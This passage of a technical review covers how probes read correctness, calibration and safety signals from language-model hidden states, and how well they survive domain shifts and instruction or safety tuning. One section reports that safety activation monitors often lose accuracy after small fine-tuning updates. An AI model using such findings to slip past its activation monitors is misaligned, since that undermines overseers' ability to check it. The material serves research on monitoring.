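So far there is little sign that nonlinear probes extract more from the hidden states than linear probes, although in principle they could, because they aren't limited to a weighted sum. Yang and colleagues found no difference in performance between linear probes and small two-layer neural networks. Carmichael found that more flexible probes helped only slightly in models where linear probes recovered little.

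*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports a much larger advantage for linear probes. The table gives the ECE of probes fitted on 600 examples and tested on 400, using hidden states taken after the model answered.

| Probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
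| Neural network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

The full figures point to overfitting. Neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the data in the experiments, so predicting 50% every time would give an ECE of at most 0.15. The neural networks had a far higher ECE than that, and logistic regression had a lower one only on factual questions. The choice of linear method also made a large difference. On factual questions, the ECE of ridge regression was more than twice that of logistic regression.

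The two studies also trained their probes differently. Yang and colleagues used validation data to choose learning rates, penalties and other settings, and most of their training sets had more than 900 questions. *Future Confidence Distillation* did not tune settings for each type of probe. With more labels or stronger penalties, its neural networks might have matched logistic regression, as neural networks did in Yang and colleagues' study.

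Radharapu and colleagues found that the choice of loss function can greatly affect even a linear probe's calibration. For the Llama 70B judge on questions with checkable answers, minimising squared error gave an ECE of 0.037, while log loss gave 0.150. Log loss also rewards accurate probabilities, but with 8,192 weights and only 4,000 training examples it tends to make a probe overconfident, whereas squared error does not reward pushing predictions past 0 or 1. On the easier RewardBench verdicts, the probe fitted with log loss had the lower ECE, 0.065 against 0.120, as we would expect if it was overconfident.

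How a probe combines tokens may matter more than what it does with the combined vector. For Eternis-Forecaster, attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, while covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.768 for a linear probe with mean pooling. For GLM-4.5-Air, a linear probe had the lowest ECE, at 0.097. These differences are fairly small, and a linear probe seems a sensible default with a few hundred to about 12,000 labels. That doesn't prove that models encode confidence linearly, since a non-linear pattern could take many more labels to find.

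CCPS, a method presented at the EMNLP language-processing conference in 2025, slightly perturbs the model's final hidden state and measures how the output changes. A small classifier is then trained to predict from these measurements whether the answer is right, because a guess should change more easily than a reliable answer.

A simple case shows why this needs a careful baseline. Suppose the model chooses letter j over letter k because its logit z(j) is higher. If we ignore any rescaling before the output, the smallest change to the final hidden state that would make the two letters equally likely has length

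(z(j) − z(k)) / ‖u(j) − u(k)‖,

where u(j) and u(k) are the letters' rows in the output matrix. The denominator is the same for every question, so for these two letters the measure of stability carries exactly the same information as the gap between their logits. CCPS uses richer measurements than this, but some of what they detect must already be visible in the output probabilities. A classifier trained on those probabilities alone would show what the perturbations add.

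## Whether a probe stays calibrated on new subjects, wordings and tasks

If a probe's calibration comes from its training labels, the probe should stay calibrated only on data that resembles the labelled examples. Its ranking could hold on a wider range of data, because ranking depends on information in the hidden states. Tests on new data mostly fit this pattern, although the ranking often gets worse too.

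### How scores can move without changing order

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on questions of which the model gets half right, then applies it to questions of which the model gets only 20% right. If right answers still produce the same kinds of hidden state as before, and wrong answers do too, Bayes' rule gives the correct new logit:

z′ = z + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π)),

where π is the old share of right answers and π′ is the new one. Here the correction is log(0.25) = −1.39, so a prediction of 70% should drop to 37% and one of 90% to 69%. Every logit needs the same correction. Without it, the probe ranks the answers as well as before, but its probabilities are far too high.

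New wording can have a similar effect even if the share of right answers stays the same. Like tuning, it can move every logit by the same amount. If that amount is 2, a prediction of 50% becomes 88%.

These two shifts can be impossible to tell apart without labels. A rise in the average score could mean the model is getting more questions right, or only that people are phrasing them differently. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers after changing the mix of classes. Under the strongest shift, calibration error grew for every system on four of the five datasets. The best repair for most systems was a form of temperature scaling followed by expectation maximisation (EM), which needs no new labels. EM corrects the predictions for an assumed mix of classes, averages them to get a better estimate of the mix, and repeats until the estimate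 settles. If new wording had moved the scores instead, EM would wrongly correct for a change in the mix.

Ranking gets worse if a dataset combines wordings that shift the scores by different amounts, because a wrong answer in one wording can then outscore a right answer in another. It also gets worse if right and wrong answers no longer differ along the direction w. AUROC then falls towards 0.5, and recalibration can do little more than predict the average success rate for every question.

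A probe's rankings can nevertheless carry over to unfamiliar material. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video question-answering models to predict whether the footage shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer. Probes fitted without any footage from one family of datasets still ranked cases from that family usefully. This result covers only ranking, so the probabilities might need recalibrating on the new footage.

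### A medical test of wording, specialty and corpus

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause is often unclear because the subject, the wording and the way people wrote the wrong answers may all have changed. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate the effects of these changes.

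One study took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes, and colloquial internet writing. This gave 4,000 statements, half of them correct. For each of four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the study fitted a logistic truth probe on 800 textbook-style statements about 400 questions. The probe read the hidden state after a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct. The study then tested each probe on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

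The table averages the results over the four models. The ECE columns use only half of the test questions, because the recalibration maps were fitted on the other half.

| Style | AUROC | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
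| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated even in the style used for training, and many were close to 0 or 1. We would expect this from a lightly penalised probe with thousands of weights and 800 training examples. Calibration was worse in new styles.

Changing the style moved the probes' scores in different directions for different models. The accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report for clinical notes imply that, of 200 statements, 100 of them correct, the probe for Gemma 3 4B classified only 15 as correct at a cutoff of 50%, while the probe for Qwen2.5 7B classified 158 as correct. Every test set was half right and half wrong, so a change in base rate can't explain these shifts. In real use, the base rate would probably change as well.

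After Platt scaling, ECE was still above 0.05 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. But that threshold is too strict for so small a test, because with 100 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The result for textbook style is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated probe would get, while the other styles probably still had some miscalibration beyond chance.

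Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted the small sample. But overfitting should also have hurt it on textbook style, where it did nearly as well. The results make more sense if they fitted the calibration maps on textbook statements and then applied them to the other styles, though it is unclear from their description of the method whether they did. If so, fitting a separate map for each style might work considerably better.

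AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on a new style and 0.031 on medical specialties left out of training. The figure for style is somewhat optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using the test statements. When they chose the layer using only textbook statements, as a user without other data would have to, the loss was 0.160. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles.

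The largest losses came from moving to another exam collection. They were 0.12 on the medical parts of MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, which PING's developers also used. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues tested two modified versions of 100 MedMCQA questions.

| Test set | Who wrote the question | Who wrote the answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | Claude, from the original | Claude, from the original | 0.78 |
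| MMLU, medical subjects | Exam authors | Exam authors | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA | Exam authors | Exam authors | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, new questions | Claude, from the original | Exam authors | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, fully rewritten | Claude, from the original | Claude, from the original | 0.73 |

Rewriting the questions in MedQA's format made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues ruled out format as the cause. By elimination, they suggest that MedMCQA's wrong options are unusually hard to detect. But AUROC recovered only when Claude also rewrote the answers (last row), as it had for the training data. Another possible explanation is that Claude worded right and wrong answers slightly differently and the probe learned that difference. The paper mentions a "distractor-expansion artefact" in the rewritten MedMCQA items. Wording can't be the full explanation, because the probe still worked moderately well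 on MMLU's original answers. A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how well wording alone predicts which are correct.

The same doubt applies to a test on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, because Claude had again written the answers. The probes for the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680, so they had some predictive power on questions written by real patients.

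Mishra and colleagues also examined the errors that Llama 3 8B's probe made with the most confidence, and found three patterns:

- The probe was certain about both versions of a question and wrong about both. For a question about p-values, it gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right one 0.003.
- It accepted plausible but wrong explanations. One answer blamed the immune system for a patient's hand pain, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. The probe gave it 1.000.
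- It rejected correct statements containing a negation, such as one saying that the drug bromocriptine was probably not the cause of a patient's symptoms. The probe gave this 0.000.

Recalibration cannot fix these errors, because it preserves the order of the scores. Platt scaling changed the two p-value scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still favour the wrong answer. More negated statements in the training data might help with the third pattern.

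P(True), which comes from the model's own output, ranked statements as well as the probe did on the two larger models. It also lost less AUROC when the style changed (0.063, against 0.095 for the probe). P(True) needed no training labels, so it could not overfit to the style of a training set.

### From trivia to other knowledge, and to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a correctness probe transfers when it reads only the question. They trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each probe, they subtracted the average hidden state before wrong answers from the average before right ones to get a direction, rather than using logistic regression. A question's score is its position along this direction.

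They compared the probe with verbalized confidence and with a logistic regression trained on text embeddings of the same trivia questions. The table gives mean AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
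| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the classifier that was given only the question did slightly better than the probe, but on the next four datasets the probe beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that correctness probes learn more than which wording signals a hard question, since otherwise the question-only classifier would have done about as well. The probe may still detect something fairly simple. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, so the signal could largely be how familiar the person is to the model.

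The probe performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, mainly because it did not transfer. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, it classified about two-thirds of the cases correctly. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and read them after the model had reasoned, and these also ranked answers well. Directions fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them reflect features of a particular dataset more than correctness in general.

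These scores are not probabilities, so the study has no ECE. Its classification results nevertheless show how badly a scale can shift. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but with the cutoff chosen on trivia it classified exactly 50.0% of cases correctly. A probe and cutoff fitted on cities reached 77.4%. (Several models also got 50.0% on GSM8K despite quite different success rates, so the scoring probably used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where putting everything in one class gives 50%.)

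The P(IK) predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on TriviaQA was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on one of them it gave low scores throughout. Training on more varied tasks improved its calibration but made it overconfident instead.

### Thresholds for answering only when confident

A system can also use a probe's prediction only when the probe is confident. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) fitted linear probes to the last prompt token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted what the model would do after reasoning in words, such as which option it would choose. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned its prediction and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise, the model reasoned as usual.

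They took the idea for the cutoff from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to limit how often predictions are wrong. In the standard version, the researcher gives each of n validation examples a score

s = 1 − (probability that the probe gave to the correct label)

and, for an allowed error rate α, takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q. For a new example, the method returns every label whose score is at most q. With 99 validation examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The returned set then contains the correct label with probability at least 90%, provided that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Examples drawn independently from one source meet this condition, but examples from a new domain generally do not. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence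 Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about its own guarantee, which no longer holds once the test data differ from the calibration data.

Ashok and May instead choose the lowest cutoff at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation set are right. This rule is sensible, but the standard guarantee doesn't apply to it, because that guarantee covers all inputs together, not just those on which the probe is confident, and a cutoff chosen this way can look better on the validation set than on new data. In one experiment, where the probe predicted whether the model would produce correctly formatted output, accuracy on confident cases fell as low as 84%.

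Across 27 classification datasets, the system still cut the computation used for generation by 65% on average and never lost more than 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Ashok and May then trained and calibrated the probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks on every dataset except the one being tested. This raised the average saving to 81% and the average loss of accuracy to 2.3 points. The probes may have been overconfident on unfamiliar data and skipped reasoning that the model needed, though the two results cover different sets of tasks.

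On one task, predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, the probes' accuracy was close to chance. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect something the model couldn't identify without outside knowledge.

This result need not contradict that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes predicted correctness from the question alone, because the two experiments involve different kinds of error. A model asked for the birth year of someone it has learned little about will probably be wrong, and its hidden states can reflect that unfamiliarity. A model that has learned a falsehood may process the question just as it would if the falsehood were true. Multiple-choice exams tend to produce this second kind of error, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. The probe for Llama 3 8B made the same mistake when it accepted the immune-system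 explanation, and Carmichael's probes were near chance when models repeated common falsehoods.

Two other differences matter. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses make the labels noisier. Ashok and May's model reasoned before answering, so it had not yet made some of its errors when the probe read the hidden state. That would also help explain the failure on GSM8K.

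Yang and colleagues' probes had some success predicting performance on exam questions, using the average over 100 answers as a less noisy label. Probes can probably often detect when a model lacks knowledge, but much less often when it has confidently learned something false. A good test would be to ask one model the same questions with and without answer options, and fit the same kind of probe to both.

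### Recalibrating for a new domain

Anyone who wants to use a probe in a new domain should start by labelling a sample of questions from that domain, because recalibrating on the old data isn't enough. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images left the ECE on cloudy ones almost unchanged, at 0.403 against 0.400. Calibration learned on old data can even make results worse. One method in *Binary Agreement* learned to calibrate token probabilities on one set of mathematics problems and did worse than the raw probabilities on another.

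The user can first check the probe's AUROC on the new sample. If it is close to 0.5, as on MedMCQA, the user needs a new probe or a different signal. If the probe still ranks answers well, the user can refit the recalibration map on part of the sample and test it on the rest. With 100 or 200 labels, Platt scaling is usually safer than isotonic regression because it estimates only two parameters. Even with 200 labels, an estimated average success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

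The user should compare the result with a constant prediction of the new success rate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies recalibration of language-model judges across domains, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one, because a constant prediction can get a low ECE just by matching the average. The user should also recalibrate the model's own confidence, P(True), on the same labels, since it may do as well as the probe.

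The next step is to draw a reliability diagram for each important subgroup, plotting the share of right answers against the probe's predicted probability. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Large errors in different subgroups can cancel out in a combined diagram. If a probe predicts 60% for two equally large groups of questions, and the model gets 75% of one and 45% of the other right, the combined point falls on the diagonal. For the medical probes, useful subgroups would include writing style and specialty. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.71 for rheumatology questions to 0.86 for nephrology questions, so the probabilities are probably more useful in some specialties than others. Small subgroups will need more labels before their diagrams are informative.

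The system should withhold a prediction when the input looks too different from the training data. One way to do this is to measure how far the new hidden state lies from those in the training set, relative to their usual spread, and send distant cases to a person. A cutoff on the probe's confidence isn't enough, because a probe can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs.

But such a filter can miss inputs where the probe fails. Mishra and colleagues found that distance from the training data did not predict where their probes would fail. Measured by surface features of the text, the online patient questions were further from MedQA than either exam collection, yet the probes for the larger models ranked the answers to them fairly well. Within MMLU, the probes did best on the short questions that looked least like MedQA's long case descriptions. Distances between hidden states might work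 better than surface features. Until someone shows that they do, an unusual input is a good reason to collect more labels, but the probe's probabilities may also be wrong on inputs that look familiar.

Changing the probe may also help. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested methods for predicting whether a model's verdicts on programs were right, then switched to a different programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to the part of the hidden state that influences the verdict had an AUROC about 0.04 higher than the best method without that restriction. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly ahead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a probe based on a Gaussian process, which is designed to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud. But on clear images, where nothing had changed, the extra caution raised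 ECE from 0.036 to 0.108.

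## Whether the information survives instruction and safety tuning, and why

Tuning changes the hidden states a model computes, even for the same questions, whereas moving a probe to a new subject changes only the questions. PING's result with a safety-tuned model suggests that medical knowledge can survive tuning, at least well enough for a probe to choose among four options.

The information may survive because training on outputs does not penalize a model for keeping it in its hidden states. Tuning may also change the model too little to remove the information, or it may change only the style of the answers. Which probes we should expect to fail depends on which explanation is right.

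### Training on outputs

Supervised tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the desired next token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the desired token's logit is p − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability. In the earlier example, the model gives 98% of its probability to the first word of a refusal and 1.4% to option B, so training pushes the refusal's logit up with strength 0.02 and B's logit down with strength 0.014. When the refusal's probability was 10%, the push on its logit was 0.90, or 45 times as strong.

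Backpropagation, which computes how to change each weight, starts from these rates, so training on the refusal nearly stops once the model refuses reliably. Training can reach that point by raising the refusal's logit, without removing the model's information about which option is right.

This argument is incomplete because the loss rewards neither erasing knowledge nor keeping it. The rest of the tuning data probably protects most knowledge, since it includes ordinary questions that require the same facts. Facts needed only for questions the model now refuses have less protection.

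Shrivastava and Holtzman's study of refused questions comes closest to testing whether the information survives tuning. They used the pretrained and tuned versions of Yi 6B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked for numbers about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, such as the average IQ of a country. They took the hidden states from a neutral phrase, "This document describes" followed by the name, which gave no hint of the question. For each question, they fitted a linear regression to predict the pretrained model's answers from its hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the tuned model's hidden states.

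On many questions, the transferred probe predicted the tuned model's answers about as well as a probe fitted to the tuned model itself. Transfer worked well for countries and often much worse for political figures and invented names. In many of the failures, the probe fitted to the tuned model also did poorly, so there may have been little linear information to transfer.

The study's labels were the models' own answers, so it did not test calibration. It also measured success with Pearson correlation, which stays the same if every prediction is 20 points too high or if the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be.

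It is also unclear how specific the surviving information is. A country's name is associated with its wealth and region, which help predict many statistics, while an invented name has far fewer associations. The better results for countries could therefore reflect these general associations more than a stored answer to each question. A probe fitted to an unrelated model's embeddings of the names would help separate these possibilities.

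Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that tuned models still use the information. The rankings from the tuned models' comparisons of two entities at a time often agreed with the values the probes predicted. For the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 on two questions about occupations. This agreement makes it more plausible that the information affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction the probe uses causes the model's choices.

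### Penalties and small updates

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ original),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers also tend to use small learning rates, and LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix further.

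However, the penalty applies only to outputs. Rotating the final hidden states and the output matrix to match would leave every output probability unchanged, so the penalty would be zero, but a probe fitted before the rotation could fail completely.

Some tuning leaves the hidden states almost unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared pretrained models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, the two versions' hidden states for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (identical directions give 1), and the AUROC of a probe fitted before this training changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because such small changes in the hidden states provide only a weak test of whether a probe survives tuning.

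The main study used four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its stronger model R1. Tsatsos fitted the probe to predict whether a request was harmful, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person".

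Distillation changed the hidden states substantially, with cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos also found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° under distillation and 17° to 34° under instruction tuning. Yet the transferred probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Probes can evidently keep working after large changes, so small updates can't fully explain why they transfer.

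A rotation of 30° costs less than it might seem to. The separation between two classes of scores is

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An AUROC of 0.50 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives 1, and 0.92 gives 2. A negative d′ means that the scores tend to put the classes in the wrong order. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, which a 30° rotation would cut to 1.57, for an AUROC of 0.87.

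On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation may have involved directions to which the probe gives little weight. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it is based on four models and one set of prompts.

Small updates can also degrade probes substantially. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted four kinds of safety probe to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tuned the models further with LoRA and applied the old probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update, and in 54% with QLoRA, which adds LoRA to a model stored at lower precision. Lower precision alone caused such a drop in about 2% of cases. The 2,520 combinations tested share the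 same two models and four sets of prompts, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent tests would be.

New probes fitted to the tuned models recovered most of the lost performance. So in most cases a refitted probe could still read the information, but it had moved away from the direction that the old probe used. Whether a model moves along that direction matters more than how far it moves, and neither a KL penalty nor a low-rank update controls the direction of movement.

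The kind of probe also mattered. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for a probe that detected personal information, but in only 8% for one fitted on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos also used. Tsatsos's good results may therefore be partly due to the choice of prompts. The studies also differed in that Duan took hidden states from the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the reply begins, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of the prompt as plain text.

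### How superficial alignment is

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge during pretraining and that later tuning mainly teaches the format and style of its answers. If this is right, tuning should cause little change in the hidden states that represent a text's content, but it may greatly change those used to produce the answer.

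Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking six pretrained models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The main prompt puts the text before the question. A language model's hidden states don't depend on later tokens, so Laubrock could compare hidden states at the text's tokens, which the question can't affect, with those at the last token before the answer.

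When probes were transferred between the pretrained and tuned models, their average loss in d′ at the text's tokens was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a probe with a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.7 would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.53.

This matters for correctness probes because many of them use the last token of the prompt. It may also explain why Duan found more damage than Tsatsos, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Moving the probe to earlier tokens in the question might help it survive tuning, but those tokens may contain less information about whether the model will answer correctly.

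After tuning, even newly fitted probes did worse at the last token on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.90 on textbook summaries. Tuning can therefore both move the information and reduce how much of it a linear probe can recover at the last token.

The good transfer at the text's own tokens is also less impressive because classifiers that used only word frequencies detected AI writing at least as well as the probes did, and tuning doesn't alter the words in the prompt. A probe for a property of the input could keep working after tuning simply because the model still has to process the same input. The correctness of the model's answer is a different kind of target, since it depends on the model as well as the text.

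Laubrock's tests with negated geography statements give better evidence about knowledge, because judging a statement that a city isn't in a given country requires knowing where the city is. The table compares probes, fitted separately to each model, with the models' own answers. Values are d′, and the maximum of 4.54 means every true statement scored above every false one.

| Model | Probe, before / after tuning | Answers, before / after tuning |
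|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 0.80 / 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | −0.88 / 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 / 4.34 | 0.06 / 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 1.97 / 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |

The probes were nearly perfect before and after tuning, so the information was available throughout. The answers of four of the pretrained models did not fully reflect it, and tuning largely fixed this. The two pretrained Gemma models seldom answered "true" or "false", so their scores are less reliable. On the questions about AI writing, tuning instead lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34. Tuning can therefore make a model's answers reflect the available information either more or less fully.

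A small amount of training can be enough to teach a model to use information it already has. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations, with or without 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing. On new articles, the model's answers had a d′ of 4.28 with the labelled examples, −0.30 without them, and 0.13 when the labels were random. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the model already had the information and mainly had to learn how to use it. But the same training on correct labels gave a d′ of −0.58 on chat messages, where AI writing has different features, so the model had learned a rule for news articles rather than a general ability to recognise AI writing.

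#### What tuning changes inside the model

Tuning can still change a model's internal representations. Laubrock copied hidden states from the tuned version of OLMo 2 into the pretrained version while the pretrained version judged negated statements. In tests on 100 pairs of statements, copying only the hidden states at the statement's own tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement from tuning, even though the pretrained model did all the later processing. Tuning must therefore have changed how the model represents the statement itself. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, so models differ in where the change occurs.

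Tuning can also change what a probe's direction represents. Laubrock fitted probes to simple statements such as "the city is in the country" and tested them on negated ones in the same model. In the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, d′ was −1.28 and −1.43, meaning the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones. They had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised tuning, probes fitted in the same way had a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05. Tests on simple statements alone would have missed this change.

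In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that some representations persist and others don't. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate factual knowledge, they gave the model a false statement but replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from a true statement. If the model's output moved towards "true", that hidden state evidently carried relevant information.

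The resulting maps were nearly the same before and after tuning, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 for the Llama models. These figures may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps.

Du and colleagues found that copying hidden states from the pretrained model into the tuned model almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the pretrained model can't use. A probe fitted before tuning may therefore still work afterward, but it may miss some of what the tuned model has learned.

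The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after tuning, but the direction associated with refusal was not. A refusal direction found in the pretrained model had limited effect on the tuned model, although one found in the tuned model worked in the pretrained model. This makes sense because teaching refusal is one of the aims of tuning. Duan found that XSTest probes were fairly stable, but those probes predict whether a request is safe, and the models had already learned to refuse before the experiment began.

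None of this explains why tuning changes a model's confidence. One possible explanation involved a small group of "entropy neurons", which can make the output probabilities more or less spread out without much direct effect on which token is most likely. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons before and after tuning, and concluded that these neurons could not account for the difference in confidence.

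A direction can remain easy to find even if its effect on the output changes. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reportedly described how the causal effects of individual features, which are patterns in the hidden states that correspond to particular concepts, often changed during post-training. A probe might keep working through such a change because it needs only a reliable association, but its success wouldn't show that the tuned model uses the information as the original did.

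Most of these tests look at one statement at a time, so they could miss changes in how a model's beliefs fit together. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a way to measure this. They fit a calibrated probe that classifies each statement as true, false or neither, and count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe classifies it as true. To test a belief P, they fit another probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the model does not appear to reject. The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which the estimated probability of P stays above a threshold.

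Dies and colleagues studied 12 instruction-tuned models and ran matched analyses on their pretrained counterparts. In the tuned models, beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities. Stability therefore provides information that an ordinary truth probe would miss. Because the method fits probes to each model's own hidden states, a similar result before and after tuning would be evidence that a new probe can recover the information from the tuned model, but not that a probe fitted before tuning would still work.

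### Why calibration can fail when ranking survives

If tuning adds the same vector d to every hidden state, it shifts all of the probe's logits by w·d and leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. With w·d = −2, a prediction of 50% becomes 12%, 70% becomes 24%, and 90% becomes 55%. Raising the bias b by 2 restores every probability, so the user needs to estimate only one number from new labelled examples.

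In practice, tuning changes different hidden states by different amounts, d(x), so its effect on the probe depends on how w·d(x) varies. If w·d(x) is proportional to the original logit, tuning stretches or compresses the logits, and Platt scaling can correct this. Rotation has a similar effect. Under the assumptions behind the cos θ formula, with equally common classes and a midpoint that stays in place, the old probe's logits become too extreme and should be multiplied by cos θ.

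Changes that depend on the subject do more harm. Safety tuning seems likely to cause these, since it teaches the model to treat some topics differently. If it lowers the logit by 2 on sensitive topics only, a prediction of 80% on such a topic drops to 35% and ranks below a prediction of 40% on an ordinary topic. A single correction for all questions can't restore the order, but separate corrections for sensitive and ordinary topics could. If the user can't identify a pattern in the changes, they need to refit the probe.

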